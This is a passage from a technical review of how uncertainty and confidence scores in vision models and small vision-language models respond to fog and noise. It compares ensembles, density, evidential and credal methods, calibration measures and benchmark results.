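| 0.50, under heavy noise | 0.98, 0.50, 0.02 | 0.43 bits | 0.57 bits |
| 0.50, after retraining on that noise | 0.54, 0.50, 0.46 | 1.00 bits | 0.00 bits |

In fog, the members still agree, and both scores are practically zero. A member would need a threshold above 0.72 to disagree, but training rules that out because such a member would misclassify more than a third of the bright objects in clear air. Hofman and colleagues' benchmark includes a method, DARE, that encourages members to diverge by making their weights as large as the training data allow. DARE would not help here, because 0.72 is an ordinary reading for a bright object and the training data determine how to classify it.

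The noisy reading produces the same predictions as the right-hand ensemble in the earlier table. The members disagree most on readings between 0.40 and 0.60, which make up about 3% of readings in clear air and 17% under noise with *σ* = 0.38. Noise therefore raises this ensemble's average epistemic score while fog leaves it near zero, the reverse of what researchers usually expect.

After retraining, the members' predictions account for the unreliability of readings, so small differences between their thresholds hardly matter. The uncertainty for this noisy reading is then almost entirely aleatoric, which matches the usual expectation. All three rows use the same formula, and only the training differs between the last two.

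A real network takes more than one number as input, so it could detect fog from low contrast across the image even if one object's brightness looks normal. Whether the ensemble members then disagree depends on whether their answers use that information.

### Density and distance in feature space

An estimator can check directly whether an image resembles the training data, rather than compare predictions. Comparing pixels works poorly, so estimators of this kind compare the network's features, the numbers that one of its late layers produces for each image.

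The Mahalanobis method begins by calculating the average feature vector *μ*꜀ of each class *c* in the training set. It also estimates a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. For a new image with features *z*, the squared distance to class *c* is

*d*² = (*z* − *μ*꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*꜀)

This distance extends a count of standard deviations to many dimensions. A large distance to the nearest class suggests an unfamiliar image. Mukhoti and colleagues note that an influential 2018 version by Lee and colleagues also needed features from several layers, adjustments to the input, and fine-tuning on unfamiliar images. If those images include fog, a fog test no longer shows how the score reacts to a corruption that is new to the system.

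Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, a method from Mukhoti and colleagues, first trains the classifier, then makes one pass through the training set to fit a Gaussian with its own covariance to the features of each class. Together these Gaussians form a mixture that assigns a density to any point in feature space, and low density means high epistemic uncertainty. The aleatoric score is the entropy of the classifier's predicted class probabilities.

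The two scores are in different units, so they can't be added to give a total. Mukhoti and colleagues trust the entropy only where the density is high, because a network can learn how ambiguous a kind of image is only from examples of that kind. A classifier trained without foggy images therefore can't reliably estimate the aleatoric uncertainty of a foggy photograph.

One test of the separation used Dirty-MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that includes deliberately ambiguous ones. Entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones, but on pictures of clothing, which were not in the training data, entropy took almost any value. Feature density separated the digits from the clothing, but only in a suitably built network. In two older architectures, the densities overlapped.

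The overlap comes from feature collapse, in which a network gives unfamiliar images the same features as familiar ones. A classifier that only has to name objects may discard an image's overall contrast because it doesn't help with the label. If a foggy image then gets the features of a clear car, the density is equally high whether the image shows a car, which makes the answer right, or a lorry, which makes it wrong.

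To prevent collapse, Mukhoti and colleagues keep distances between features roughly in line with distances between images:

*K*₁ × image distance ≤ feature distance ≤ *K*₂ × image distance

The lower bound stops different images from being mapped to the same features, and the upper bound stops tiny changes to an image from causing huge changes in its features. Two techniques encourage the network to satisfy both bounds: residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, and spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input.

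The lower bound should help the score react to fog, which changes nearly every pixel. But strong Gaussian noise also changes nearly every pixel, and the bound applies to any change. Unless the training set contains similar noise, the density can fall and the epistemic score can rise. With noisy training images, the clouds would also cover noisy features, and the entropy could then show the ambiguity.

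Some distance methods fail to separate the two kinds of uncertainty even on familiar images. DUQ learns a central point for each class and bases its score on the distance to the nearest centre. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that an ambiguous image can fall between two centres and seem far from both, as an unfamiliar image would.

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty detected unfamiliar images well on a fairly easy test. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and house numbers as the unfamiliar images, its AUROC was 0.979. AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a random unfamiliar image above a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. An ensemble's mutual information reached 0.972, and a single network's entropy reached 0.944. On ImageNet-O, a harder set of unfamiliar objects, the density score of a standard ResNet-50 reached only 0.594. Both tests differ from fog on a familiar car, where the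 object still belongs to a known class.

### Evidential networks

An evidential network estimates how much evidence it has for each class, as well as the class probabilities. It expresses the evidence as imaginary counts of past examples. With *K* classes and a count *n*ₖ for class *k*, the probability of that class is

*p*ₖ = (*n*ₖ + 1)/(*N* + *K*)

where *N* is the sum of all the counts. The epistemic score, called vacuity, is *K*/(*N* + *K*). It is 1 when there is no evidence and approaches 0 as the evidence grows.

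Suppose the two classes are again "pedestrian" and "post". Counts of 0 and 0 give each class a probability of 0.5, with a vacuity of 1. Counts of 49 and 49 also give each class a probability of 0.5, but the vacuity is 0.02. An unfamiliar foggy shape should produce the first result, and a familiar kind of noisy shape should produce the second. Methods define the aleatoric score differently. For one evidential method, Hofman and colleagues use one minus the top probability. This score is 0.5 in both cases, so it is high even when the network has no evidence.

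The counts should fall in fog, but the basic method does not ensure that they do. The network outputs the counts directly, and training adjusts them only on the training images, so a foggy image may or may not get low counts.

Posterior Networks address this by calculating the counts from feature density. According to *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025), the count for each class is the number of its training images multiplied by the density of that class at the new image's features. When those features are far from every class, the counts approach zero and the probabilities become nearly equal. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* also uses feature density in an evidential network, with spectral normalisation to make the density more meaningful. Such methods should react to fog if the features preserve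 its effects, and unfamiliar noise can also push the counts towards zero. However, like other density methods, they are weak when the features collapse.

Estimating density does not guarantee that a method will detect unfamiliar images well. In Hofman and colleagues' benchmark, both the basic evidential method and the Posterior Network were among the worst at this task. The networks were trained on ImageNet and tested on photographs of textures and wild species, not on fog. The Posterior Network compressed each image into 16 numbers before estimating its density, which may have removed some of what made the unfamiliar images unusual.

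### Sets of probabilities

Credal methods give a set of plausible predictions instead of averaging them into one. The simplest version takes an existing ensemble and records the lowest and highest probability that any member gives to each class. If three members give "pedestrian" probabilities of 0.98, 0.02 and 0.5, the set contains every probability from 0.02 to 0.98. If all three give 0.5, it contains only 0.5.

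In the usual scores, the highest entropy among the predictions in the set is the total uncertainty, the lowest is the aleatoric part, and the difference is the epistemic part. For the interval from 0.02 to 0.98, the highest entropy is 1 bit, at 0.5, and the lowest is 0.14 bits, at either end, so the epistemic part is 0.86 bits.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe another option, which uses a generalised Hartley measure for the epistemic part. With two classes, this is simply the width of the interval. The same three predictions now have 0.96 bits of epistemic uncertainty and 0.04 of aleatoric, while the entropy split gave 0.57 and 0.43. Scores from different formulas are therefore not comparable, even when they come from the same ensemble. (All three formulas also face objections of principle, which come later.)

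The set depends on extremes, so one outlying member has a large effect. Suppose nine members of an ensemble give 0.98 and one gives 0.02. The mutual information is 0.38 bits, but the gap between the highest and lowest entropy in the set is still 0.86 bits. This should make a credal score more sensitive to fog that affects only one member's output, but also to a single member that behaves erratically in noise. If every member makes the same error in fog, the set stays narrow and the credal score also fails to detect the error.

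Some credal methods are designed to create useful disagreement between ensemble members during training. The credal relative likelihood method in Hofman and colleagues' benchmark gives members a strong initial bias towards different classes and stops training each one when it fits the data to a chosen degree. For inputs on which the training data provide little information, part of this bias should remain, so the members' predictions should differ. This method and ordinary ensembles both clearly beat a single network at detecting the textures and wild species.

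Caprio and colleagues build the set from several evidential networks and use the split to explain why the system abstains. It abstains when total uncertainty is too close to its maximum and, where it can, reports which kind dominates. Both three-member ensembles have the maximum total uncertainty of 1 bit, so the system would abstain on both. It would report mostly aleatoric uncertainty for the ensemble whose members all give 0.5, and mostly epistemic uncertainty for the ensemble whose members disagree.

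Their less compute-intensive method, IDEC, runs only one evidential network to make predictions. It widens the network's predicted probabilities into intervals by an amount that engineers set beforehand on separate data. At one setting, a prediction of 0.5 becomes the interval from one-third to two-thirds. The calculation uses the probabilities but not the amount of evidence behind them, so evidence counts of 0 and 0 give the same interval as counts of 49 and 49. Similarly, a foggy image and a noisy one with the same probabilities get identical scores.

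## How is a fall in confidence measured and compared fairly?

The simplest measure of how a model reacts to fog or noise is the confidence drop, which is calculated using only the model's probabilities on clean and corrupted versions of the same images. For example, a hypothetical classifier might get 90% of clean images right with a mean confidence of 0.92. An experimenter then makes two copies of each clean image, adding fog to one and noise to the other.

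| Images | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence drop | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90 | 0.92 | n/a | 0.02 |
| Fog | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Noise | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

Confidence fell more in noise than in fog, but it fell less relative to the loss of accuracy, so the larger drop does not make it a better warning of noise. In noise, accuracy fell by 0.40 and confidence by less than half of that. In fog, accuracy fell by 0.20 and confidence by 0.12. The model ends up more overconfident in noise, at 0.24 compared with 0.10 in fog.

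The columns are linked by simple arithmetic:

overconfidence after = overconfidence before + accuracy loss − confidence drop

For noise, this gives an overconfidence of 0.02 + 0.40 − 0.18 = 0.24. A drop in confidence can be judged too small or too large only relative to the loss in accuracy. If noise had lowered accuracy by only 0.05, the same 0.18 drop in confidence would have left the model underconfident by 0.11.

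An average drop in confidence also doesn't show how the drop varies across images. An average of 0.12 could mean that confidence fell by 0.12 on every image, or that it fell by 0.60 on a fifth of them and stayed the same on the rest. The second pattern is more useful to a system that has to decide when to brake, provided the affected images are the ones the model gets wrong. Drops from classifiers with different numbers of classes aren't directly comparable either, because confidence can't go below 0.5 with two classes but can fall to 0.001 with a thousand.

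### Calibration error

Overconfidence can be zero when a model is too sure of some answers and not sure enough of others. Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents this cancellation by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and comparing confidence with accuracy inside each bin:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*n*) |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of predictions in bin *b* and *n* is the total. Suppose half of a model's predictions have a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8, and the other half have a confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.7. The model's overconfidence is zero, but its ECE is 0.10.

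ECE depends partly on the bins. With few images in a bin, accuracy differs from confidence by chance, and the absolute value counts every such difference as error. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) used 15 equal-width bins, and on one dataset 80% of the predictions for familiar kinds of image fell in the top bin. Repeating the calculation with equal numbers of predictions per bin changed the differences in ECE being studied by at most 0.7 percentage points. The paper also checked two measures without bins. One of these, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, coded as 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. It responds to accuracy as well as calibration, so it can't replace a separate report of each.

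Good calibration on clean images doesn't guarantee good calibration on corrupted ones. In *COD10K-C* (2026), a benchmark for detecting camouflaged objects, the model SINet-v2 had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on clean images, 0.024. Under corruption its ECE rose to 0.039, while that of another model, RobustCODLite, rose only from 0.029 to 0.035.

A model can also have a low ECE when its confidence is useless for identifying wrong answers. For example, if it is right on 70% of foggy images and gives every image a confidence of 0.70, its ECE is zero, but its right and wrong answers have the same confidence. ECE also does not distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

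### Following each answer through the corruption

The measures so far average over a whole set of images. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead compares a model's answer to each question before and after corruption. It tests 13 vision-language models, which take an image and a text question as input, on 849 multiple-choice questions. Nineteen corruptions at five severities produced 80,655 corrupted versions of these questions, in which only the image changed.

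The first measure is the entropy shift, which is the normalized entropy for the corrupted image minus that for the clean image. Normalized entropy is the entropy of the probabilities over the answer options divided by its maximum, so it ranges from 0 to 1. A positive shift means the probability has spread out over the options.

The second is the confidence–correctness alignment shift. For a single answer, the alignment gap is

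|1 − confidence| if the answer is correct, and |0 − confidence| if it is wrong

and the shift is the gap after corruption minus the gap before. A correct answer at 0.9 has a gap of 0.1. If fog turns it into a wrong answer at 0.6, the gap becomes 0.6 and the shift is +0.5, where positive means worse.

| Answer before and after corruption | Share of cases | Mean entropy shift | Mean alignment shift |
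|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, still correct | 39.9% | +0.029 | +0.019 |
| Correct, then wrong | 12.0% | +0.106 | +0.679 |
| Wrong, then correct | 4.8% | +0.012 | −0.516 |
| Wrong, still wrong | 43.2% | +0.012 | −0.006 |

Accuracy fell by a net 7.2 points because corruption changed 12.0% of answers from right to wrong and 4.8% from wrong to right. Sui and colleagues chose questions whose answers changed under corruption, so these shares don't estimate how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

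The Robustness Alignment Score combines the shifts in alignment and entropy into one number. It reverses the sign of the alignment shift, so that higher is better, and subtracts a penalty if alignment worsens while entropy falls. Suppose a correct answer at 0.6 confidence becomes a wrong one at 0.9, and entropy falls by 0.3. The alignment shift is +0.5, and the score is −0.5 − (0.5 × 0.3) = −0.65. A similar penalty applies if alignment improves while entropy rises.

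Sui and colleagues note that the alignment shift does not test calibration. A model that is right 90% of the time with a constant confidence of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, yet the average gap between its confidence and its correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong) is 0.18. If fog lowers both accuracy and confidence to 0.7, the model stays perfectly calibrated, but the average gap rises to 0.42. The measure therefore counts some appropriate caution as damage. It is best at showing which answers changed, and overconfidence or ECE is needed to judge whether confidence fell by the right amount.

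### Changes in the two uncertainty scores

The obvious way to measure the change in the epistemic or aleatoric score is again to subtract its mean on clean images from its mean on corrupted ones, but the two changes are hard to compare. Suppose fog raises an ensemble's expected entropy (the aleatoric score) from 0.30 to 0.50 bits and its mutual information (the epistemic score) from 0.02 to 0.08 bits. The aleatoric score rises by more bits (0.20 against 0.06), but the epistemic score quadruples while the aleatoric one rises by two-thirds. An author could cite the absolute increases to claim that fog mainly affects aleatoric uncertainty, or the relative increases to claim that it mainly affects epistemic uncertainty.

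Scores such as feature density aren't measured in bits, so the difference between their values on clean and corrupted images can't be compared directly with a difference in bits. One remedy is to divide each change by the score's standard deviation on clean images. A more common one is to measure how well each score separates corrupted images from clean ones using AUROC, which has the same scale whatever units the score uses.

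### Detecting corrupted images

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every clean image has a confidence of 0.990 and every foggy one 0.989, the AUROC for separating the two sets is 1, although confidence has dropped by only 0.001. So a high AUROC shows that a corruption shifts the score consistently, but not that the shift is large enough to matter.

Researchers also use the AUROC to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A score can do well on one of these two uses and badly on the other. For example, a score that flagged every foggy image would detect fog very well, but it would not help find the 30% of foggy images that the invented classifier gets wrong.

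Conversely, a score may appear to detect corruption only because the model makes more errors on corrupted images. Su and colleagues checked for a similar problem when detecting unfamiliar kinds of object, by repeating the test using only images that the model classified correctly. On their largest ImageNet task, the AUROC of one minus the top probability fell from 0.723 to 0.684, so most of the signal did not depend on errors. The same check would work for fog and noise.

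Some papers report AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, instead. When the task is to detect corrupted images, precision is the share of flagged images that are corrupted, and recall is the share of corrupted images that the score flags. The chance level of AUPR is the proportion of corrupted images in the test, which is 50% if the clean and corrupted sets are the same size, so AUPRs from tests with different proportions aren't comparable.

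Two 2026 papers report AUPR for separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-10-C. Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026) introduce DAPPr in *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*. DAPPr outputs evidence for each class, like an evidential network, but trains with a loss derived from possibility theory, an alternative to probability theory. The table gives their figures, in percent, averaged over 19 corruptions.

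| Method | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 56.4 | 61.9 | 65.9 | 69.9 | 75.0 |
| Basic evidential network | 54.8 | 59.0 | 62.5 | 65.9 | 70.2 |
| F-EDL, a more flexible evidential network | 59.0 | 65.1 | 69.5 | 73.9 | 78.7 |
| DAPPr | 58.8 | 65.2 | 69.8 | 74.3 | 79.7 |

Detection improves steadily with severity, and at severity 1 every method is within ten points of chance. At severity 2, *GEM-FI* reports 59.4 for its full method, below the ordinary network's 61.9. Small gaps between the two papers' own methods mean little because the papers used different network architectures. The papers also describe the positive class differently (clean images for Ni and colleagues, corrupted ones for *GEM-FI*), and swapping the classes generally changes the AUPR.

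Both papers call the score in this test aleatoric. DAPPr's score is one minus the top probability and *GEM-FI* uses the top probability itself, so both tests measure only confidence. Confidence falls in both fog and noise, as the invented example showed. Neither table gives the epistemic score on the same images, so we can't tell whether that score responded more, less or in the same way.

The test also conflicts with the usual expectation that fog should leave the aleatoric score unchanged. If that expectation is right, an ideal aleatoric score would detect fog no better than chance, and a high AUPR would be a fault. But in the tables, a higher AUPR counts as better for every corruption.

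The averaging makes it impossible to check how a method does on fog and noise separately. An average of 70 could come from a method that scores 70 on both, or from one that scores 90 on noise and 50 on fog. Each corruption makes up only a nineteenth of the average, so if a method's AUPR on fog rose by 20 points and nothing else changed, its average would rise by about 1 point. That is roughly DAPPr's lead over F-EDL at severity 5.

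### Equal severity numbers are not equal doses

Splitting the average into separate figures for fog and noise would help, but comparing the two at "severity 3" would still be unfair because ImageNet-C's design doesn't ensure that they are equally harmful at the same severity. Even two kinds of noise can differ. *SwordBench* found that Gaussian noise visibly reduced the accuracy of CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, from severity 3, while photon noise did so only from severity 4.

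The ImageNet-C fog levels are especially uninformative for some current models. Fauzan and Surya tested five small vision-language models at all five severities, and overall accuracy varied by only 2.2 percentage points. When they varied the visibility in a physical fog model instead, accuracy varied by 55.4 points. In ImageNet-C, fog severities 3 and 4 differ only in how rough the cloud pattern is.

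Corruptions matched by how much they change the image can still reduce accuracy by very different amounts. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) set severities using two standard measures of similarity between a clean image and its corrupted copy. They tested three classifiers that first score an image for human-readable concepts and then choose a class. At severity 5 on ImageNet, Gaussian noise reduced accuracy to between 5% and 9%, while masking out patches reduced it to between 47% and 54%. On a dataset of bird photographs, the ranking of corruptions also depended on the classifier, with fog the mildest for one but not for the other two.

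Corruptions also have to be compared on the same images. In *GRAPE-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about video, fog lowered the accuracy of 23 models by an average of 8.7 points, and night-time conditions lowered it by 6.4. But the benchmark applies different corruptions to different videos, and the paper warns that the ranking reflects those videos and the chosen settings. Night-time conditions might have lowered accuracy more than fog did if they had been applied to the fog videos.

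### Comparing at equal accuracy loss

Comparing two corruptions is fairer when each is adjusted to reduce the model's accuracy by the same amount. By the arithmetic above, if both are applied to the same clean images, the model is then more overconfident under the corruption that lowers its confidence less.

Su and colleagues used this method in August 2026 to compare corruption with another kind of change. They trained networks to name broad categories such as "dog" from some breeds or species, then tested them on others. The networks were less accurate on the new animals and objects, even though the images were clear. The researchers asked whether confidence would fall as far as it does when corruption causes the same loss of accuracy.

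They applied all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, at all five severities, to test images of the familiar breeds and species. For each corruption, this gave a curve of confidence drop against accuracy loss. They then interpolated along each curve to the point where the accuracy loss equalled the loss on new subtypes, and averaged the confidence drops at those points. The average included only corruptions whose five severities produced accuracy losses both below and above the loss on new subtypes.

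| Dataset | Approximate accuracy loss | Corruptions that qualified | Confidence drop, corruption | Confidence drop, new subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 30 points | 14 | 18.6 points | 10.8 points |
| Living things, 17 categories | 32 points | 11 | 19.0 points | 8.9 points |
| Non-living things, 26 categories | 39 points | 11 | 23.1 points | 16.2 points |
| iNaturalist, 25 categories | 13 points | 3 | 8.3 points | 3.8 points |

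Confidence fell by an average of 17.3 points under corruption and 9.9 points on new subtypes. The new subtypes were unfamiliar but clear, which is a reason not to treat the size of a confidence drop as a measure of unfamiliarity. The iNaturalist row uses only three corruptions because most of the others exceeded the target even at severity 1.

The result may depend heavily on training. It comes from one architecture, ResNet-50, trained from scratch. In a control on the ImageNet task, Su and colleagues calculated how much confidence the network lost per point of accuracy. From scratch, the ratio was 0.76 for corruption and 0.37 for new subtypes. With a network already trained on ImageNet, the ratios were 0.56 and 0.52, so the difference almost disappeared. (The table implies a ratio of about 0.6 for corruption from scratch, so the control probably used a different average.)

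The same method can compare fog with noise. In the invented example, fog lowered accuracy by 0.20 and confidence by 0.12. Suppose one milder level of noise lowers accuracy by 0.10 and confidence by 0.03, and the next lowers them by 0.30 and 0.13. Linear interpolation halfway between these levels gives a drop of 0.20 in accuracy and 0.08 in confidence. The model is then overconfident by 0.14 in noise and 0.10 in fog, so noise is still worse, but by much less than the original figure of 0.24 implied.

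Matching works only if both corruptions can lower accuracy by the target amount. ImageNet-C fog changed the accuracy of Fauzan and Surya's models so little that it could not be matched to a noise level that lowers accuracy by 20 points. For such models, an experimenter can use thicker fog, or plot accuracy and confidence against visibility in metres and look for the range where accuracy has collapsed but confidence has not.

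Two corruptions can also reduce accuracy equally but cause different amounts of each kind of uncertainty. The dark-and-bright classifier was wrong 25% of the time under the strongest ImageNet-C noise, and retraining could not reduce that. In fog with 100 m visibility, it would also be wrong about 25% of the time for objects roughly 15 m away, but retraining would cut the error to about 4%. A confidence score could correctly fall by the same amount in both cases. An epistemic score that works should be clearly higher in the fog, and the number of mistakes could not explain the difference because the error rates are equal.

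## How do confidence and uncertainty scores respond to fog?

Confidence is the easiest score to track as fog thickens, because every classifier produces it. In October 2026, Fauzan and Surya tracked it in five small open vision-language models, each with 2 to 5 billion parameters. They used 1,000 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and thickened the fog until it hid everything.

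### Confidence as visibility falls

Fauzan and Surya applied the standard fog formula, using an estimated distance for every pixel, at eight visibilities that halved from 250 m down to 1.95 m. They drew a red box around one object after adding the fog, so that the box stayed visible, and asked the model to name the object from four options, three of which were objects absent from the picture. Each category appeared as a wrong option about as often as it was the correct answer, so a model could not score well by favouring common objects.

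The internal confidence is the probability the model gives its top option, rescaled so that the probabilities of the four options add up to 1. Each model was also asked to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. In separate runs, a fifth option, worded either "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" or "I don't know", let the model abstain. The table shows the results for one model, Qwen3-VL-2B.

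| Visibility | Accuracy | Internal confidence | Stated confidence | Abstains ("too unclear") | Abstains ("I don't know") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 62.5 m | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 31.3 m | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 15.6 m | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 7.8 m | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| 3.9 m | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
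| 1.95 m | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

All five models kept nearly their full accuracy down to a visibility of 62.5 m, then failed over a narrow range. Accuracy fell halfway from its clean value to chance (0.25) at visibilities of 12.1 to 15.9 m, depending on the model. That is very thick fog for these scenes. At 12.4 m, the halfway point for Qwen3-VL-2B, an object at the typical scene depth of 13.8 m keeps only about 1.3% of its contrast.

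At a visibility of 1.95 m, accuracy was at or near chance for every model, but four of the five still had a mean internal confidence of 0.68 to 0.84. Qwen3-VL-2B had lost 0.74 in accuracy but only 0.19 in confidence, which left it overconfident by 0.56. At visibilities of 15.6 m and below, in fog and in a similar underwater test, three of the models were right only 45% to 50% of the time even when their confidence in an answer was at least 0.9.

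The fifth model, SmolVLM2, was underconfident. Its confidence was 0.70 on clean images, where its accuracy was 0.85, and fell to 0.38 in the thickest fog.

### The blind spot

Fauzan and Surya summarise the gap between failure and warning in one number, the blind-spot width:

*W* = log₁₀(*V*acc / *V*aware)

*V*acc is the half-way visibility for accuracy. *V*aware is the half-way visibility for a warning signal, such as confidence falling toward chance or the abstention rate rising toward 100%. If *W* is 0, accuracy and the signal reach their half-way points at the same visibility. If *W* is 1, visibility has to fall by another factor of ten after accuracy reaches its half-way point before the signal reaches its own.

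For Qwen3-VL-2B, confidence would be half-way to chance at about 0.63. It never fell below 0.80, so *V*aware must be less than 1.95 m and *W* must be at least log₁₀(12.4/1.95), or 0.80. The lower bounds on *W* for the four confident models range from 0.79 to 0.86, so their confidence reaches its half-way point at less than a sixth of the visibility at which their accuracy does.

These bounds depend on where the experiment stopped, and thicker fog would probably not have brought confidence down. On a plain grey image with a red box, Qwen3-VL-2B had an internal confidence of 0.82, about the same as in the thickest fog. The other three confident models also had nearly the same confidence on the grey image as at 1.95 m. All four are therefore highly confident when the image contains no useful information, with or without fog.

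Confidence falls over the same range of visibility as accuracy, or slightly earlier, but levels off much too high. If we take each model's confidence on the grey image as the floor instead of chance, the half-way visibilities for the four confident models are roughly 14 to 17 m, compared with 12 to 14 m for accuracy. It would therefore also be slightly misleading to say that confidence falls late.

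Confidence can still rank answers fairly well in moderate fog. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.98 at 62.5 m and 0.89 at 15.6 m. It fell to 0.53 at 1.95 m, where the right answers were lucky guesses that no score could have identified.

Stated confidence was even less useful for most of the models. In a smaller test on 300 images, the researchers told Qwen3-VL-2B to give a low number if the image was too unclear. Its stated confidence at 1.95 m then averaged 0.96, up from 0.90 with the ordinary wording. The exception was the larger Qwen3-VL-4B, whose stated confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.61.

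### When the models can abstain

Abstention tracked the errors much better than confidence did. When given the "too unclear" option, the four confident models abstained on 85% to 97% of questions at 7.8 m. Their blind-spot widths ranged from −0.21 to −0.06, so abstention reached its half-way point slightly before accuracy did. The fog evidently affected the models' outputs, even though their confidence in the four ordinary options hardly reflected it.

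The wording affected the result for Qwen3-VL-2B. With "I don't know", its width was 0.18, so visibility had to fall by a further factor of 1.5. SmolVLM2 chose the "too unclear" option on 96% of clean images, so that choice could not be used to measure its response to fog.

Abstention almost disappeared when the question changed to "Is the object inside the red box a car?" (or another category), with "Yes", "No" and "too unclear" as the options. At 7.8 m the four confident models abstained on at most 10% of these questions. Without the option to abstain, they nearly always answered "No" in the thickest fog, with a mean internal confidence of 0.92 to 1.00. They were right about half the time only because "No" was the correct answer to half the questions. Their high confidence may mean that they found no sign of a car, rather than that they found evidence that the object was something else.

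### How far the visibility results reach

Accuracy was 0.24 to 0.30 on the grey image and about the same when the researchers paired each question with the wrong photograph. The models therefore needed the right picture to do well, so the fall in accuracy measures lost visual information.

The ImageNet-C fog levels, equivalent to visibilities of 110 m down to 55 m, are all much lighter than the fog in which these models fail. The equivalence is rough, because the matching visibility varied between images by a factor of six to eight at each severity. Fauzan and Surya matched the images by their remaining contrast, a method they chose after their original one gave visibilities that did not fall steadily as severity increased.

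The visibilities in metres depend on the estimated distances, so doubling every distance would double the half-way visibilities but leave *W* unchanged. The fog was uniform and synthetic, with no blur from scattered light. Of the five models, one was tested on only 600 of the images and another on only 400, and there was no human comparison. Much larger models may behave differently, as the result for Qwen3-VL-4B's stated confidence suggests.

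An object detector can fail in the opposite way, with confidence falling early. Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, trained a drone detector on clear-sky images and tested it at ten fog levels. Its main accuracy measure fell by 96% between clear air and the thickest fog, largely because of missed drones and low confidence. In one example, the detector's confidence fell over the two lightest levels, and from the third level on it reported no drone. Detectors normally discard boxes with low confidence, so the drone was missed without any warning. The fog in this test was always thickest at the centre of the image, where most of the drones were, so its levels can't be converted into visibility distances.

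### Segmentation and depth in Foggy Cityscapes

Street scenes contain more distant objects, so thinner fog can degrade them. Foggy Cityscapes adds synthetic fog to Cityscapes, a dataset of urban street images with a label for every pixel. Its three fog densities have attenuation coefficients of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre, which correspond to visibilities of about 780, 390 and 200 m by the 2% convention.

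Landgraf, Hillemann and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Study on Multi-task Uncertainty Quantification in Semantic Segmentation*, trained networks on clear Cityscapes images to label each pixel and estimate its depth. They compared a single network with an ensemble of ten. The usual accuracy measure in segmentation, mean intersection over union (mIoU), divides the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the total area they cover for each class, then averages over the classes. A pixel is flagged if its entropy is above the average for its image.

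| Fog density (per metre) | mIoU, single / ensemble | ECE, single / ensemble | Wrong pixels flagged, single / ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.738 / 0.755 | 0.028 / 0.015 | 0.592 / 0.609 |
| 0.005 | 0.707 / 0.727 | 0.035 / 0.028 | 0.602 / 0.627 |
| 0.01 | 0.674 / 0.699 | 0.054 / 0.056 | 0.606 / 0.637 |
| 0.02 | 0.609 / 0.639 | 0.078 / 0.045 | 0.593 / 0.644 |

Accuracy fell steadily and calibration got worse as the fog thickened, although the ensemble's calibration error was lower in the thickest fog than at the middle density. The single network flagged about the same share of its wrong pixels throughout, while the ensemble flagged slightly more in thicker fog. Depth estimation followed a similar pattern, with root mean squared error rising from 7.5 to 9.8 for the single network and from 7.2 to 9.2 for the ensemble. The single network flagged a steady share of its bad depth estimates,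 about 0.47, while the ensemble's share rose from 0.49 to 0.52.

The flagged share shows only whether the wrong pixels remained among the more uncertain ones in their own image. It doesn't show whether uncertainty rose with fog, because the threshold scales with the image's average entropy. If fog doubled the entropy of every pixel, the average would double too, and the same pixels would be flagged. A car deciding whether to slow down would also need the overall level of uncertainty.

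Two years later, the same research group tested newer components in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich, 2026). They took the image encoder of SAM2, a segmentation model trained on a very large collection of images and videos, added a new decoder, and trained it on clear Cityscapes images. They then compared four uncertainty methods with the plain network. The sub-ensemble has ten decoders that share one encoder. Test-time augmentation runs the network on flipped and rescaled copies of the image and averages the results. The table gives percentages for clear images and the densest fog.

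| Method | mIoU, clear → fog | ECE, clear → fog | Wrong pixels flagged, clear → fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 76.6 → 54.0 | 1.0 → 3.1 | 76.2 → 80.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 76.1 → 54.5 | 1.3 → 5.7 | 80.2 → 81.4 |
| Sub-ensemble | 74.4 → 51.1 | 0.7 → 4.8 | 91.7 → 89.5 |
| Test-time augmentation | 76.8 → 56.5 | 1.8 → 7.5 | 81.3 → 77.4 |
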